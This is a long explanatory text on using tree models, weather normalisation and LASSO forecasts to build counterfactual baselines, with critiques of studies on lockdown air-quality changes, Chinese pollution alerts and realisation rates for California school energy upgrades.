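In New York, weather affected electricity demand because people heat and cool their homes. Its effect on air pollution is more direct, because wind and air mixing control how far exhaust spreads before it reaches a monitor. As a rough rule, the concentration of a locally emitted pollutant is proportional to emissions divided by wind speed. If a lockdown halves emissions in a week when wind speed also halves, a roadside monitor will record about the same concentration as before.

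Jephcote, Hansell and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in air quality during COVID-19 ‘lockdown’ in the United Kingdom*, set out to explain two seemingly contradictory reports from early April 2020. Newspapers reported that pollution had fallen by 40 to 60 percent, while the government warned of pollution episodes that reached the top of its ten-point scale. Britain was having its sunniest April since 1929, and light easterly winds let local emissions build up and brought in polluted air from continental Europe.

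Analysts separate the effects of weather and emissions using the approach Benatia applied to electricity, training a model on weather and calendar variables from ordinary years. The calendar variables stand in for emissions, which nobody measures hour by hour. The hour of the day captures rush hours, the day of the week captures commuting, and the day of the year captures heating. Given the weather recorded during the event, the model forecasts what pollution would have been with normal emissions. Most studies of this kind use tree models.

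### Growing a tree

A regression tree forecasts by sorting past cases into groups and averaging each group. The table shows invented concentrations for six days of nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), a gas that comes largely from vehicle exhaust, in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³).

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Day | NO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | weekday | 58 |
| 2 | weekday | 54 |
| 2 | weekend | 38 |
| 5 | weekday | 30 |
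| 6 | weekend | 16 |
| 7 | weekday | 26 |

The average is 37, and the squared distances of the six days from it add up to 1,342. The algorithm tries every way of splitting the days in two on one predictor, and keeps the split that leaves the smallest sum of squared distances from each group's own average. Separating weekdays from weekends leaves 1,042. Separating wind below 3.5 metres per second from wind above it leaves 328, the lowest of all, so the tree begins there. The algorithm then repeats the search within each group. Both groups split best into weekdays and weekends, which reduces the sum to 16. The finished tree gives four forecasts:

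- calm weekday: 56
- calm weekend: 38
- windy weekday: 28
- windy weekend: 16

Suppose the monitor shows 34 on a calm weekday during a lockdown. If the same date a year earlier was a windy weekday with a reading of 28, comparing the two dates suggests that pollution rose by 6. The tree's forecast for a calm weekday is 56, so the estimated effect is a fall of 22.

If the algorithm kept splitting until every day had its own group, the tree would fit the data exactly, including the noise. Analysts therefore set a minimum group size, often five observations.

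### Forests and boosting

A single decision tree is unstable because changing a few days of data can alter the first split and everything below it, so a random forest averages many trees. *Counterintuitive PM2.5 Increases During COVID-19 Lockdown in Ilo, Peru* used typical settings. It grew 500 trees, each on a random sample of the days drawn with replacement. Because some days are drawn more than once, each tree uses about 63 percent of the days. At each split, the algorithm considers only a random third of the predictors, which makes the trees less alike.

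This matters because of how averaging works. If each tree's forecast has variance σ², and the forecasts of any two trees have a correlation of ρ, the average of B trees has

variance = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

With ρ = 0.4, a forest of 500 trees has about 60 percent less variance than a single tree. Lowering ρ would reduce the variance further, while adding more trees would barely change it.

The days left out of a tree's sample can serve as its test data, but they lie between days used to fit the tree, so the test has the same weakness as the random split in the New York study. In *CAFE-AQI* (2026), a study of air quality in Bangladesh, the error from a random split was 37 percent lower than the error on a future year.

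Boosting builds small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors the previous ones left. The forecast for all six days starts at 37. The best single split of the errors is again at 3.5 metres per second, with calm days averaging 13 above the forecast and windy days 13 below. The algorithm adds only part of this correction, say half, which moves the forecasts to 43.5 and 30.5. The best split of the remaining errors is between weekdays and weekends, because the forecast is on average 5 too low on weekdays and 10 too high on weekends. Half of that correction gives 46 for a calm weekday and 25.5 for a windy weekend. After hundreds of steps the forecasts also fit the noise, so analysts stop adding trees when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

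### Why trees cannot continue a trend

The forecast from a tree or a random forest is an average of outcomes that monitors have already recorded, so it cannot fall outside their range. Boosted trees add up corrections and can go slightly outside the range, but their forecasts stop changing once a predictor has passed its last split point.

Where the air has been getting cleaner, tree models overstate the benefit of a later event such as a lockdown. Suppose NO₂ on comparable days averaged 40 in 2017, 38 in 2018 and 36 in 2019. A straight line gives 34 for 2020. A tree with the year as a predictor can't separate 2020 from 2019, because it has no data from 2020. It therefore forecasts 36, or 37 if it also groups 2018 with those years. If a lockdown then lowers the level from 34 to 24, the estimated fall is 12 or 13 instead of 10.

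Trees can't extrapolate a trend, so one remedy is to fit a line to the trend, fit the trees to the residuals, and add the two forecasts. The analyst must then choose where the line starts, and that choice changed the estimate of German excess deaths by tens of thousands. The trees' inability to extrapolate is useful for weather, though. On a day hotter than any in the record, a tree repeats its forecast for the hottest days it was fitted to, while a high-degree polynomial could give almost any value.

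### The United Kingdom in April 2020

Jephcote and colleagues fitted boosted trees separately for each monitoring site and pollutant, using hourly data from 2017 to 2019. The predictors were the weather, the hour, the weekday, the season and a long-term trend. They trained each model on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest. The event period ran from 30 March to 3 May 2020. Traffic on England's main roads that April was 69 percent lower than a year earlier.

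They kept a site only if its model reached an R² of at least 0.75 on the test data. R² is the share of the variation that the model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

The table compares the lockdown weeks with the same weeks of 2017 to 2019 and with the forecast. PM2.5 means particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, and NOx is NO₂ plus nitric oxide, another exhaust gas.

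| Pollutant | Change from 2017–19 | Sites | Change from forecast | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO₂ | −38.3% | 107 | −36.8% | 73 |
| NOx | −38.0% | 110 | −41.4% | 53 |
| Ozone | +7.6% | 56 | +9.3% | 55 |
| PM2.5 | −16.5% | 47 | −42.9% | 27 |

Ozone rose because there was less traffic exhaust, which contains the nitric oxide that destroys ozone. Adjusting for the weather made little difference to the estimates for NO₂ and ozone. It multiplied the estimated fall in PM2.5 by 2.6, because the tree-based model forecast high levels in calm weather with easterly winds and the monitors recorded much lower ones.

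British traffic is unlikely to explain a 43 percent fall in PM2.5. Road transport accounts for only 11 percent of PM2.5 emissions even in central London, according to *Further improvement in London's air quality* (Tong, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Much of the other particle pollution arrives from elsewhere, and other European countries were also in lockdown, so the easterly winds may have carried cleaner air than in earlier years. In that case, the gap is a real effect of lockdowns in other countries, not in Britain. The paper that reports the 43 percent fall also gives inconsistent figures. It puts the average forecast at 22.6 µg/m³ and the average fall at 17.0 µg/m³, which would be 75 percent.

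The trend is a smaller problem. The models included a trend term, but trees cannot extend the trend into 2020. If NO₂ had been falling by 5 percent a year and the forecast stayed at the 2019 level, correcting the forecast would lower the estimated reduction from 36.8 to 33.5 percent.

### What the R² filter removes

The filter uses only data from before the lockdown, so it does not favour sites where pollution fell a lot. But it limits the model results to places where local weather and the calendar predict pollution well. It removed a third of the NO₂ sites, over 40 percent of the PM2.5 sites and more than half of the NOx sites. The share of NO₂ sites at roadsides rose from 44 to 52 percent, although most people do not live beside a main road, and only one of five urban industrial sites remained.

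The filter also makes the two NO₂ figures in the table hard to compare, because they differ in both method and sites. At roadside sites, NO₂ fell 47.9 percent compared with earlier years and 38.4 percent compared with the forecast. Some of the difference may come from the nine roadside sites that the filter removed. Repeating the comparison with earlier years on the remaining 38 would show how much.

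R² is also a doubtful measure of a site's baseline, because it depends on how much the pollution varies. Suppose readings at a busy road have a standard deviation of 20 µg/m³ and the model's R² is 0.8. The typical error is 20 × √0.2, or about 9 µg/m³. At a quiet site with a standard deviation of 8 µg/m³ and an R² of 0.5, it is under 6 µg/m³. The filter keeps the road and drops the quiet site, even though the quiet site's forecast is more accurate. A high R² for single hours also doesn't rule out a small constant bias, which is the error that matters for a five-week average. A better test would fit each model to 2017 and 2018, forecast the same five weeks of 2019, and report the error in the five-week average for every site.

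### One year of data in Makkah, five in the United States

Habeebullah, Munir and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling the Effect of COVID-19 Lockdown on Air Pollution in Makkah*, had data from only one ordinary year, 2019, for five sites. Their model is a sum of splines rather than a tree model, with one spline each for temperature, wind speed, wind direction, humidity, hour, weekday and day of the year. With a single year of data, the day-of-year curve cannot separate seasonal patterns from one-off events in 2019, so a dusty week that May would be treated as part of every May. The model also cannot detect a trend. The R² values of 0.85 to 0.91 come from randomly chosen hours of 2019, so they don't show how well the model forecasts another year.

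The city's traffic depends on pilgrims, whose numbers peak during Ramadan and the Hajj. Both events move about 11 days earlier each year, so a model that uses the Gregorian calendar predicts the crowds on the wrong days. This has little effect on an average over March to August, because both events fell within those months in 2019 and 2020.

The paper's main conclusion is that adjusting for the weather makes the changes smaller, but its own site figures show larger falls after adjustment for two of the three pollutants, NO₂ and PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres). It reports that NO₂ fell by 58.66 percent in the raw data and 13.40 percent against the model. The first figure is the sum of the changes at four sites, and the second is a four-site total divided by five. The correct averages are 14.7 and 16.7 percent. The reported raw fall of 12 percent for PM10 is also a sum. The average is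 2.4 percent, compared with 9.7 percent against the model.

Dey, Tyagi and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual time series analysis of short-term change in air pollution*, used five years of weekly averages for US states. Their model forecasts each week from earlier weeks, the same season in earlier years, its own past errors, and the temperature, humidity and rainfall. Unlike a tree-based model, it can continue a trend. To get forecast intervals, they separated each state's record into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, resampled the remainder, and recombined the parts to make 1,000 artificial records. They fitted the model to each record and forecast 16 weeks from 1 January 2020.

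Each state declared its emergency partway through those weeks, and the authors used the earlier weeks to correct the forecast:

estimated fall = median of (observed − forecast) before the declaration − median of (observed − forecast) after it

If the forecast is 2 units too high throughout, the error cancels. Any real reduction from before the declaration also cancels, as with the correction for New York.

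NO₂ fell significantly in 34 of 36 states, by 3.1 parts per billion on average. PM2.5 fell significantly in 16 of 48, and the average fall was only 0.3 µg/m³. As a placebo test, the models were trained on 2015 to 2018 and used to forecast early 2019. In most states the average errors were smaller than in 2020, as expected if something unusual happened in 2020. The main weakness is that the models leave out wind speed, which was among the strongest weather predictors in the UK study, so a windy spring could look like a fall in emissions.

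### Two estimates for each Chinese city

In *Impact of COVID-19 Lockdown on NO2 Pollution and the Associated Health Burden* (2024), Li applied two methods to the same lockdown in 31 Chinese cities. One was a random forest for each city, trained on the winters and springs of 2017 to 2019. The predictors included the number of days before or after the Lunar New Year, a holiday that closes factories on different dates each year. The other was a version of difference-in-differences, a method that usually compares a place that an event affected with one that it did not. Li compared each city with its own earlier years:

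effect = (2020 − earlier years, during lockdown) − (2020 − earlier years, before lockdown)

The average estimated fall in NO₂ is 16 µg/m³ with the forests and 12 µg/m³ with difference-in-differences. The two methods' estimates for a single city can differ by much more.

| City | Random forest | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | −29 | −25 |
| Shanghai | −18 | −15 |
| Beijing | −26 | −3.7 |
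| Hohhot | −11 | −18 |

Li's explanation is that low winds trapped pollution during the lockdown and only the forests adjust for this. That is plausible for Beijing, which had severe haze that winter. But the forests may also have overstated the fall. They use the year as a predictor, and NO₂ in China had been falling for years, so a forecast stuck at the 2019 level would be too high. Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap like this by subtracting the gap in the weeks before lockdown.

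Subtracting each forest's average error in those same weeks, as in the US study, would show how much of the difference comes from the trend. Li checked those weeks with the index of agreement, a score that is 1 for perfect forecasts, but did not report the average error. The index was 0.91 on the data used to fit the forests and 0.58 on the years left out, a sign that the forests had fitted a good deal of noise.

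### Weather normalisation

Tree models can also remove the effects of weather from the whole record, including the event period, before researchers look for a change. Grange and Carslaw (2019), in *Using meteorological normalisation to detect interventions in air quality time series*, did this with random forests. In the port of Dover, sulphur dioxide fell clearly in the weather-normalised record when limits on sulphur in ships' fuel tightened.

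The analyst trains a model to predict pollution from the date, the calendar and the weather. For each hour, the analyst keeps the date and time, swaps in the weather from a randomly chosen hour, and runs the model, repeating this a few hundred times. The average of these predictions is the pollution expected at that hour in typical weather, and the averages for all hours make up the normalised record. Because the training data include the event, this record is not a business-as-usual forecast, and the analyst still needs a counterfactual to compare it with.

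The effect of a short event can be understated because the model has to capture the drop through the date variable. Suppose pollution falls from 100 to 60 for one week, and a tree groups that week with three ordinary weeks. The tree predicts 90 for all four weeks, so the normalised record shows a fall of 10 instead of 40.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking machine learning weather normalisation*, measured this smoothing by simulating a policy. They replaced a set period of weather-normalised NOx data from Marylebone Road, a busy London street, with lower values from a site away from traffic. Then they added the weather effects back and normalised the result again. The usual method understated the inserted drop by up to 42 percent when it lasted one week.

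The alternative method estimates how much each hour's weather raises or lowers pollution at average emissions, and divides the measured value by that factor. If still air raises pollution by 25 percent and the monitor shows 75, the normalised value is 75 / 1.25 = 60. A sudden drop in pollution still shows in the result because the calculation starts from the measurement. The alternative removed over 90 percent of the bias in the artificial tests, but those tests favoured it because their data combined weather and emissions by multiplying, and the method removes the weather by dividing. For the real lockdown, the usual method gave a reduction about 17 percent smaller than the alternative did after one week and 10 percent smaller after a month, and the difference was insignificant after three months.

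### Lockdown and the Ultra Low Emission Zone in London

*Using Explainable Machine Learning to Interpret the Effects of Policies* (Ma, Graham and Stettler, 2023) combined weather normalisation with regression discontinuity. Regression discontinuity fits one trend to the days before an event and another to the days after it, and takes the jump between them at the event date as the effect. The London lockdown lowered NO₂ by an average of 12 percent at 45 roadside sites and 7 percent at 33 sites away from main roads, but did not affect PM2.5.

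These falls are much smaller than the UK estimate of 37 to 38 percent. Ma and colleagues rightly object that simply comparing 2020 with earlier years ignores the weather and the long-term improvement in air quality. But the UK study's tree models adjusted for the weather and still gave a fall of 36.8 percent, and the trend accounts for only a few points of the gap. Smoothing does not explain the gap either, because correcting a 12 percent fall for a 17 percent understatement raises it only to about 14 percent.

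The two methods also measure different things. A discontinuity estimates the change around one date, and changes well before or after that date tend to become part of its fitted trends. The tree forecasts cover five weeks. National road traffic had already fallen to 81 percent of its early March level by 20 March, before the lockdown, and it kept falling afterwards, from 49 percent on 24 March to about 36 percent at the end of April.

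Both methods can be checked against a rough calculation from traffic data. Road transport produces about half of London's NO₂, and traffic fell by up to 65 percent, so NO₂ should have fallen by about 30 percent if road emissions fell in proportion to traffic. Lorries pollute more than cars and their traffic fell less, which lowers the figure somewhat. Over the five weeks, the tree forecasts are probably closer to the truth than the discontinuity estimate.

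Estimates of the Ultra Low Emission Zone's effect vary even more widely. From April 2019, drivers of older, more polluting vehicles had to pay £12.50 a day to enter central London. Tong and colleagues used random forests to adjust for the weather, then compared London with a weighted average of control sites in other British cities. They compare their estimate for roadside NO₂ in central London with earlier studies' estimates for matching periods.

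| Earlier study | Method | Its estimate | Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater London Authority | Difference-in-differences, 2017 as the starting point | −34.0% | −17.0% |
| Prieto-Rodriguez and others | Difference-in-differences with weather variables | −19.0% | −17.3% |
| Ma, Graham and Stettler | Weather normalisation and regression discontinuity | −1.6% | −17.4% |

The Greater London Authority's starting point predates an earlier charge on polluting vehicles, so its 34 percent estimate includes the effect of that charge. The discontinuity estimate is at the other extreme, probably because drivers changed vehicles gradually, which shows up mostly as a trend rather than a jump. The share of vehicles below the standard fell from 39.1 percent in March 2019 to 29.3 percent in April and 25.8 percent in September.

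London's Ultra Low Emission Zone expanded to all of Greater London in August 2023, and Tong and colleagues found no detectable effect on NO₂, NOx or PM2.5. By then only 7.4 percent of vehicles failed the emissions standard. Owners had known for years that the rules were spreading, and the city had paid many of them to scrap old vehicles. Any improvement from replacing a car in 2022 is in the pre-event data, so the counterfactual already includes it. The estimate therefore measures the effect of introducing the charge in the outer zone, which can be close to zero even if the policy as a whole reduced pollution.

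### Alert days unlike any training day

Chinese cities issue yellow, orange or red alerts when they forecast severe pollution, and then restrict factories, building work and traffic. Dai, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Significant benefits of pollution alerts for cleaner air and better health*, estimated the effect of these measures in 57 northern cities from 2018 to 2022. They excluded alert days from their models' training data because pollution on those days already reflects the measures. They also excluded one day before and three days after each alert.

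Leaving alert days out of the training data removes most of the dirtiest days. Alerts are issued in winter, in stagnant air, when heating emissions are high. A model trained on the remaining days will tend to forecast too little pollution in those conditions, especially if it is a tree model, which cannot predict far beyond the values in its training data. The baseline is then too low, and the alerts look less effective than they are.

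To correct it, the authors used 2013 to 2016, when alerts were rare or absent.

1. For each city, they worked out what share of winter days the alerts had removed from the 2018–2022 data.
2. They removed a matching share of winter days from 2013–2016, choosing days with very high PM2.5.
3. They trained a model on the remaining days of 2013–2016 and forecast the days they had removed.
4. They divided observed by forecast pollution on those days to get a correction factor, and multiplied the alert-day forecasts for 2018–2022 by it.

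Suppose the removed days averaged 200 µg/m³ and the model forecast 160, giving a correction factor of 1.25. If the later model forecasts 96 for an alert day, the corrected baseline is 120. With an observed level of 75, the estimated reduction is 45, compared with 21 without the correction.

On average, alerts lowered PM2.5 by 44.3 µg/m³, or 38 percent, and NO₂ by about 15 percent. The fall in PM2.5 is estimated to have prevented about 54,000 deaths.

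The correction assumes that models trained without the worst days underpredict by the same proportion in both periods. But the cities upgraded boilers, closed small factories and moved homes to cleaner fuels, which may have changed how much pollution rises in a cold, still week. Dai and colleagues tested the assumption by applying correction factors from 2013–2014 to the high-pollution days of 2015–2016. In most cities the corrected forecasts were slightly too low but within 10 percent of the observations. This is good evidence that the factors remain valid for two years, but the study applies them for up to nine.

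A more serious problem is that the historical days were chosen because observed PM2.5 was high, while cities issue alerts because they forecast high pollution. Suppose a model correctly forecasts an average of 150 for four similar days, and the readings are 120, 140, 160 and 180. The two dirtiest days average 170, so the correction factor is 170 / 150 = 1.13, although the model has no bias. A city that issues an alert in advance cannot know on which days chance will raise pollution, so real alerts need no such correction. The test on 2015–2016 cannot reveal this error because its days were chosen in the same way.

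If the factors are 10 percent too large, the estimated number of prevented deaths should be about a quarter lower. The published averages imply a baseline of about 117 µg/m³ and an observed level of about 72. Correcting the error would lower the baseline to 106 and the reduction from 44 µg/m³ to 34. Recalculating the factors from historical days chosen by their weather, for example the stillest and coldest winter days, could check for this error.

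## Energy upgrades in California schools

Energy upgrades happen one school at a time, whereas a lockdown affects a whole city at once. Researchers can therefore use schools without an upgrade to measure how far the forecasts drift in ordinary conditions.

Between 2008 and 2014, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a utility in northern California, paid rebates to school districts that replaced lighting, air conditioning and other equipment. Its records include the electricity that engineers expected each upgrade to save. Burlig, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning from Schools about Energy Efficiency*, compared those promises with hourly meter readings from 1,931 schools, 911 of which made a total of 2,484 upgrades. They report the result as a realisation rate:

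realisation rate = measured savings / expected savings

There are good reasons to expect a rate below 100 percent. Most of the engineers' estimates assume a generic commercial building, and schools are open for fewer hours than many commercial buildings. Staff may also use an air conditioner more once it costs less to run. The rate matters for public spending because, after a 2012 ballot measure, California set aside $1 billion over three years for a similar programme.

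The expected savings averaged roughly 5 to 7 percent of an upgraded school's consumption, depending on the averaging method. A baseline that is 2 percent too high would therefore raise the savings estimate by an amount equal to about a third of the expected savings.

### The LASSO

Schools differ in their opening hours, equipment and habits, so Burlig and colleagues fitted a separate model for each school and each hour of the day, using only days before the school's first upgrade. The candidate predictors were the day of the week, the month, holidays, temperature, combinations of these, and the electricity use of schools that never had an upgrade. Across all schools and hours, the models have more than 12 million candidate predictors in total. Each model has a few thousand, but often only a few hundred days of data, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

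The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) solves this by adding a penalty on the size of the coefficients. For n days of data and p predictors, it chooses the coefficients b₁ to bₚ and a constant a that minimise

(1/2n) × Σ (y − a − b₁x₁ − … − bₚxₚ)² + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₚ|)

The first part is the usual squared error. The second part grows with the size of every coefficient, and λ sets how fast. With λ at zero, the method is least squares. With a very large λ, every coefficient is zero and the forecast is the school's average.

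The effect is easiest to see when the predictors are uncorrelated and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Each LASSO coefficient is then the least-squares coefficient moved towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. Suppose least squares gives 8 for temperature, 3 for weekdays and 0.5 for some irrelevant combination of the two. With λ = 1, the LASSO gives 7, 2 and 0. This drops the irrelevant predictor but slightly understates the effects of the useful ones.

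Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, would shrink the coefficient of 0.5 but never to zero, because a small coefficient adds almost nothing to the penalty once it is squared. The LASSO penalty grows at the same rate however small the coefficient is, so the LASSO leaves a predictor out unless including it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds.

The method can cope with thousands of candidate predictors because λ needs to rise only slowly as more are added. Suppose a school has 400 days of data and its energy use typically varies by 10 kWh around the true pattern. A useless predictor then gets a least-squares coefficient that is typically about 10/√400 = 0.5 by chance. The largest of p useless coefficients is roughly 0.5 × √(2 ln p), which is 1.5 for 100 predictors and 2.0 for 3,000. With 30 times as many candidates, λ therefore needs to be only a third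 larger to keep the useless ones out.

The typical model kept fewer than 100 predictors. About 70 percent of the models included the electricity use of at least one other school, and the median model included ten. The median school's models had no holiday variable, probably because other schools' electricity use already reflects holidays. When two predictors carry nearly the same information, the LASSO often keeps one and drops the other more or less by chance. The selected predictors are therefore a poor guide to what drives a school's electricity use, but this does little harm to a forecast.

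Burlig and colleagues left time trends out of the candidate variables because the forecasts extend far beyond the data used to fit the models, and an error in the slope could dominate them, as it did in the forecasts of German deaths. Without a trend, the models cannot capture a gradual change in electricity use, so the comparison with other schools has to correct for it.

### Choosing the penalty by cross-validation

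Increasing λ always raises the in-sample error, so choosing λ requires data that the model was not fitted to. In cross-validation, the software sets aside part of the pre-upgrade data, fits the model to the rest with many values of λ, and measures the error for each value on the part it set aside. It repeats this with other parts and averages the errors for each λ.

Burlig and colleagues chose the largest λ whose average squared error was within one standard error of the lowest. Suppose the error is 90 at λ = 1, with a standard error of 3, and it is 92 at λ = 2 and 104 at λ = 4. Their rule picks λ = 2, because 92 is within 3 of 90 and the simpler model is about as good. Another rule picks the λ with the lowest error, which here is 1.

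The test held out whole weeks instead of random days. But most of those weeks fall between weeks used to fit the model, so the test cannot detect a slow drift in electricity use.

The schools without upgrades allow a better test. In a placebo test on about a thousand of these schools, Burlig and colleagues gave each one a random dummy date, fitted its models to the data before that date, and forecast everything after it. The table shows the distribution of R², the share of variation that the forecasts account for, across these forecasts. A negative value means that the forecast did worse than always predicting the average of the data it was forecasting.

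| Model | Worst tenth falls below | Median | Best tenth exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO, lowest-error λ | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| LASSO, larger λ | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| LASSO with other schools' use, lowest-error λ | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| LASSO with other schools' use, larger λ | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Random forest for each hour | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| One random forest for all hours | −1.81 | 0.39 | 0.70 |

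Data from other schools improved the forecasts far more than the choice of algorithm did. The larger λ barely worsened the median forecast and improved the worst ones. But a tenth of the preferred forecasts explained less than 12 percent of the variation, so the estimate for any single school is unreliable. The average error matters more for the programme as a whole, and it was small. Observed use at the untreated schools averaged 0.23 kWh an hour below the forecast, compared with average use of 33 kWh.

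### Subtracting the forecast errors of other schools

Suppose engineers promised that an upgrade would save a school 5 kWh an hour. In the months after the upgrade, the model forecasts 60 kWh an hour and the meter shows 54. Budget cuts also shorten the school day across the state during those months, and the models' forecasts could not account for this.

| | Forecast | Observed | Observed minus forecast |
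|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded school | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| Schools without upgrades, same months | 35 | 33 | −2 |

The forecast alone gives savings of 6 kWh, or 120 percent of the promised savings. But the other schools, which had no upgrade, also used 2 kWh less than forecast. If the shorter day lowered use by the same amount everywhere, the upgrade saved 6 − 2 = 4 kWh, or 80 percent of the promised savings.

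Burlig and colleagues make this comparison for all schools at once with a regression:

observed − forecast = β × upgraded + school constants + calendar-month constants + error

The variable "upgraded" is 1 at a school after its first upgrade and 0 otherwise, so −β is the average saving. The school constants, one for each combination of school, hour of the day and month of the year, remove recurring errors, such as forecasts that always run high at one school in August. The calendar-month constants, one for each month of the seven years, remove shocks common to all schools. The regression also has a constant for the whole forecast period, in case the forecasts become biased outside the data used to fit them.

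The method assumes that without the upgrades, forecast errors at the two groups of schools would have moved in parallel. This is more plausible than assuming the same of electricity use, because the forecasts already adjust for weather and the school calendar. Enrolment, staffing and test scores did not change noticeably around the upgrades, which gives the assumption some support. But if a school also started switching off its computers at night in the month it changed its lights, the estimated effect of the upgrade would include both savings.

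The upgraded schools were also larger, which can distort the comparison. They used 57 kWh an hour on average, and the others used 33. If the shorter day in the example cut use by the same percentage everywhere, the drop would be 2 kWh at the smaller schools and 3.4 at the larger ones. The true saving from the upgrades would then be 2.6 kWh, but the subtraction would still give 4. Measuring the errors as percentages of the forecast would correct for this, though the analyst would have to convert the result back into kWh to compare it with the promised savings.

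The correction for common shocks was large in the real data. Adding the calendar-month constants to the regression, so that schools are compared within the same month, lowers the estimated saving from 3.92 to 2.42 kWh an hour. Simply subtracting the untreated schools' average makes a much smaller correction. Upgraded schools used 3.62 kWh an hour less than forecast and untreated schools used 0.23 less, a difference of 3.39. But these two averages cover different months, since untreated schools typically entered the data two years later and their dummy dates were random.

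The regression therefore attributes 1.5 kWh, nearly two fifths of the apparent saving, to changes common to all schools. Some of this may be real savings from the upgrades. Almost half the schools had upgrades, and many had several, so if savings grew over the years, the calendar-month constants would absorb part of that growth.

### How much of the promise arrived

A standard panel regression skips the forecast and applies the same constants directly to electricity use. The table compares the two approaches, with savings in kWh an hour and the realisation rate in brackets.

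| Constants in the regression | Standard regression | With LASSO forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| School and hour | 2.88 (68%) | 3.64 (86%) |
| School, hour and month of the year | 3.47 (81%) | 3.92 (92%) |
| The same, plus a time trend | 2.15 (52%) | 3.17 (75%) |
| School and hour, plus calendar month | 1.26 (31%) | 2.10 (53%) |
| School, hour and month of the year, plus calendar month | 1.74 (43%) | 2.42 (60%) |

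The last row is the preferred one. Burlig and colleagues also ran versions that leave out extreme readings or schools with extreme promised savings. Across all versions, they estimate that the upgrades delivered 12 to 86 percent of the promised savings using standard regressions and 52 to 98 percent using the LASSO, with a central estimate of 60 percent.

Much of the width of both ranges comes from regressions that omit calendar-month constants and so cannot remove common shocks. With those constants, the LASSO estimates run from 52 to 64 percent and the standard ones from 12 to 43 percent. The range of 52 to 64 percent understates the uncertainty. The central estimate has a standard error of 0.49 kWh, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 36 to 84 percent, even if the expected savings are exactly right.

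The LASSO estimates were also much less sensitive to outliers. Dropping the highest and lowest 1 percent of readings cut the preferred standard estimate from 43 to 23 percent. Trimming the forecast errors in the same way moved the LASSO estimate from 60 to 61 percent. A hot afternoon at a large school produces an extreme meter reading, but not an extreme error if the model forecasts it well.

Replacing the LASSO with other algorithms gave savings of 2.20 to 2.46 kWh, so the choice of algorithm mattered much less than the choice of comparison. Estimates that agree across algorithms can still share a bias, and detecting it requires a case where the true effect is known, such as a randomised experiment.

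Errors in the recorded upgrade dates probably make the savings look too small. If a school changed its lights two months before the date on record, the model's training data include two months of reduced use, and the baseline is too low. Dropping the three months on either side of each recorded date raised the realisation rate from 60 to 68 percent. This also removed some schools from the sample, so date errors may not explain the whole rise.

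Burlig and colleagues also tested whether schools saved more where engineers had predicted larger savings. Each additional kWh the engineers predicted came with about 0.5 kWh saved, or 0.64 without the schools with the most extreme predictions. Random errors in the engineers' predictions lower this figure, because the schools with the largest predicted savings tend to be those where the engineers overestimated most. Some predictions were plainly wrong. The records for 5 percent of schools implied that upgrades would halve electricity use.

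### From 24 to 78 to 60 percent

The central estimate changed several times before publication. *Energy Upgrades Fall Far Short of Projected Savings*, an October 2017 article in the education trade publication THE Journal, reported 24 percent from the first version. Burlig and colleagues gave 53 percent in a June 2018 draft, 78 percent in April 2019, and 60 percent in the printed 2020 paper.

The measured savings fell only slightly between the last two versions, from 2.61 to 2.42 kWh an hour. This alone would have lowered the realisation rate from 78 to 72 percent. The other 12 points of the drop come from a change in the expected savings, the rate's denominator, which can be calculated by dividing each version's measured savings by its realisation rate.

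| Version | Calendar-month constants | Measured savings | Expected savings | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | no | 4.17 | 4.3 | 96% |
| April 2019 | yes | 2.61 | 3.3 | 78% |
| Printed, 2020 | no | 3.92 | 4.3 | 92% |
| Printed, 2020 | yes | 2.42 | 4.0 | 60% |

The two versions define expected savings differently. Suppose engineers promised a school 2 kWh from an upgrade at the start of 2010 and another 4 kWh from one at the start of 2013. The April 2019 version uses the total promised so far, which is 2 kWh for the first three years and 6 kWh for the next two. The printed version uses the school's average, 3.6 kWh, in all five years. Both give the same total, so they agree when the regression has no calendar-month constants.

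The regression that calculates average expected savings uses the same constants as the one for measured savings. When expected savings rise over the years, the calendar-month constants remove part of the rise as if it were common to all schools. This lowered the denominator to 3.3 in April 2019. The printed version uses each school's average, which does not rise, so the constants remove much less.

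If the real savings also arrived in steps, the calendar-month constants removed part of them from the numerator too. The April 2019 method keeps the ratio right by removing the same share from the denominator. The printed rate is then too low, because the printed version removes that share only from the numerator. Dividing the printed savings by the April 2019 denominator gives about 72 percent. But the steps are only as accurate as the recorded dates, and PG&E told the researchers that the accuracy of those dates varied a lot.

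The dates may also explain the 24 percent in the 2017 version. The printed paper includes a variant that counts upgrades gradually as they are completed, instead of switching a school from "not upgraded" to "upgraded", and its realisation rate is also 24 percent. Burlig and colleagues consider that figure too low because the gradual measure depends on the date of every upgrade, not only the first. If the 2017 version used a similar measure, that would explain its result, but the match could be a coincidence. The rise from 53 to 78 percent is harder to explain because the number of schools changed and hourly readings replaced three-hour blocks.

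Other researchers cannot easily settle the matter because they must request the electricity data from PG&E. Burlig and colleagues have published their code, but an agreement with the utility prevents them from releasing the data.

### When no unaffected units exist

If California had upgraded every school in the same month, the calendar-month constants would have absorbed the entire effect. The analyst would have had to rely on the forecasts alone, which gave savings of about 3.6 kWh an hour, or 86 percent of the promised savings. The preferred estimate is 1.2 kWh lower. That difference is only 2 percent of the schools' electricity use, but it is half the size of the preferred estimate.

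The Machine Learning Control Method of Cerqua and colleagues is for cases like this, where an event affects every unit or has side effects on units it doesn't directly affect. It uses panel data, which follow many units over time, and works even with few periods.

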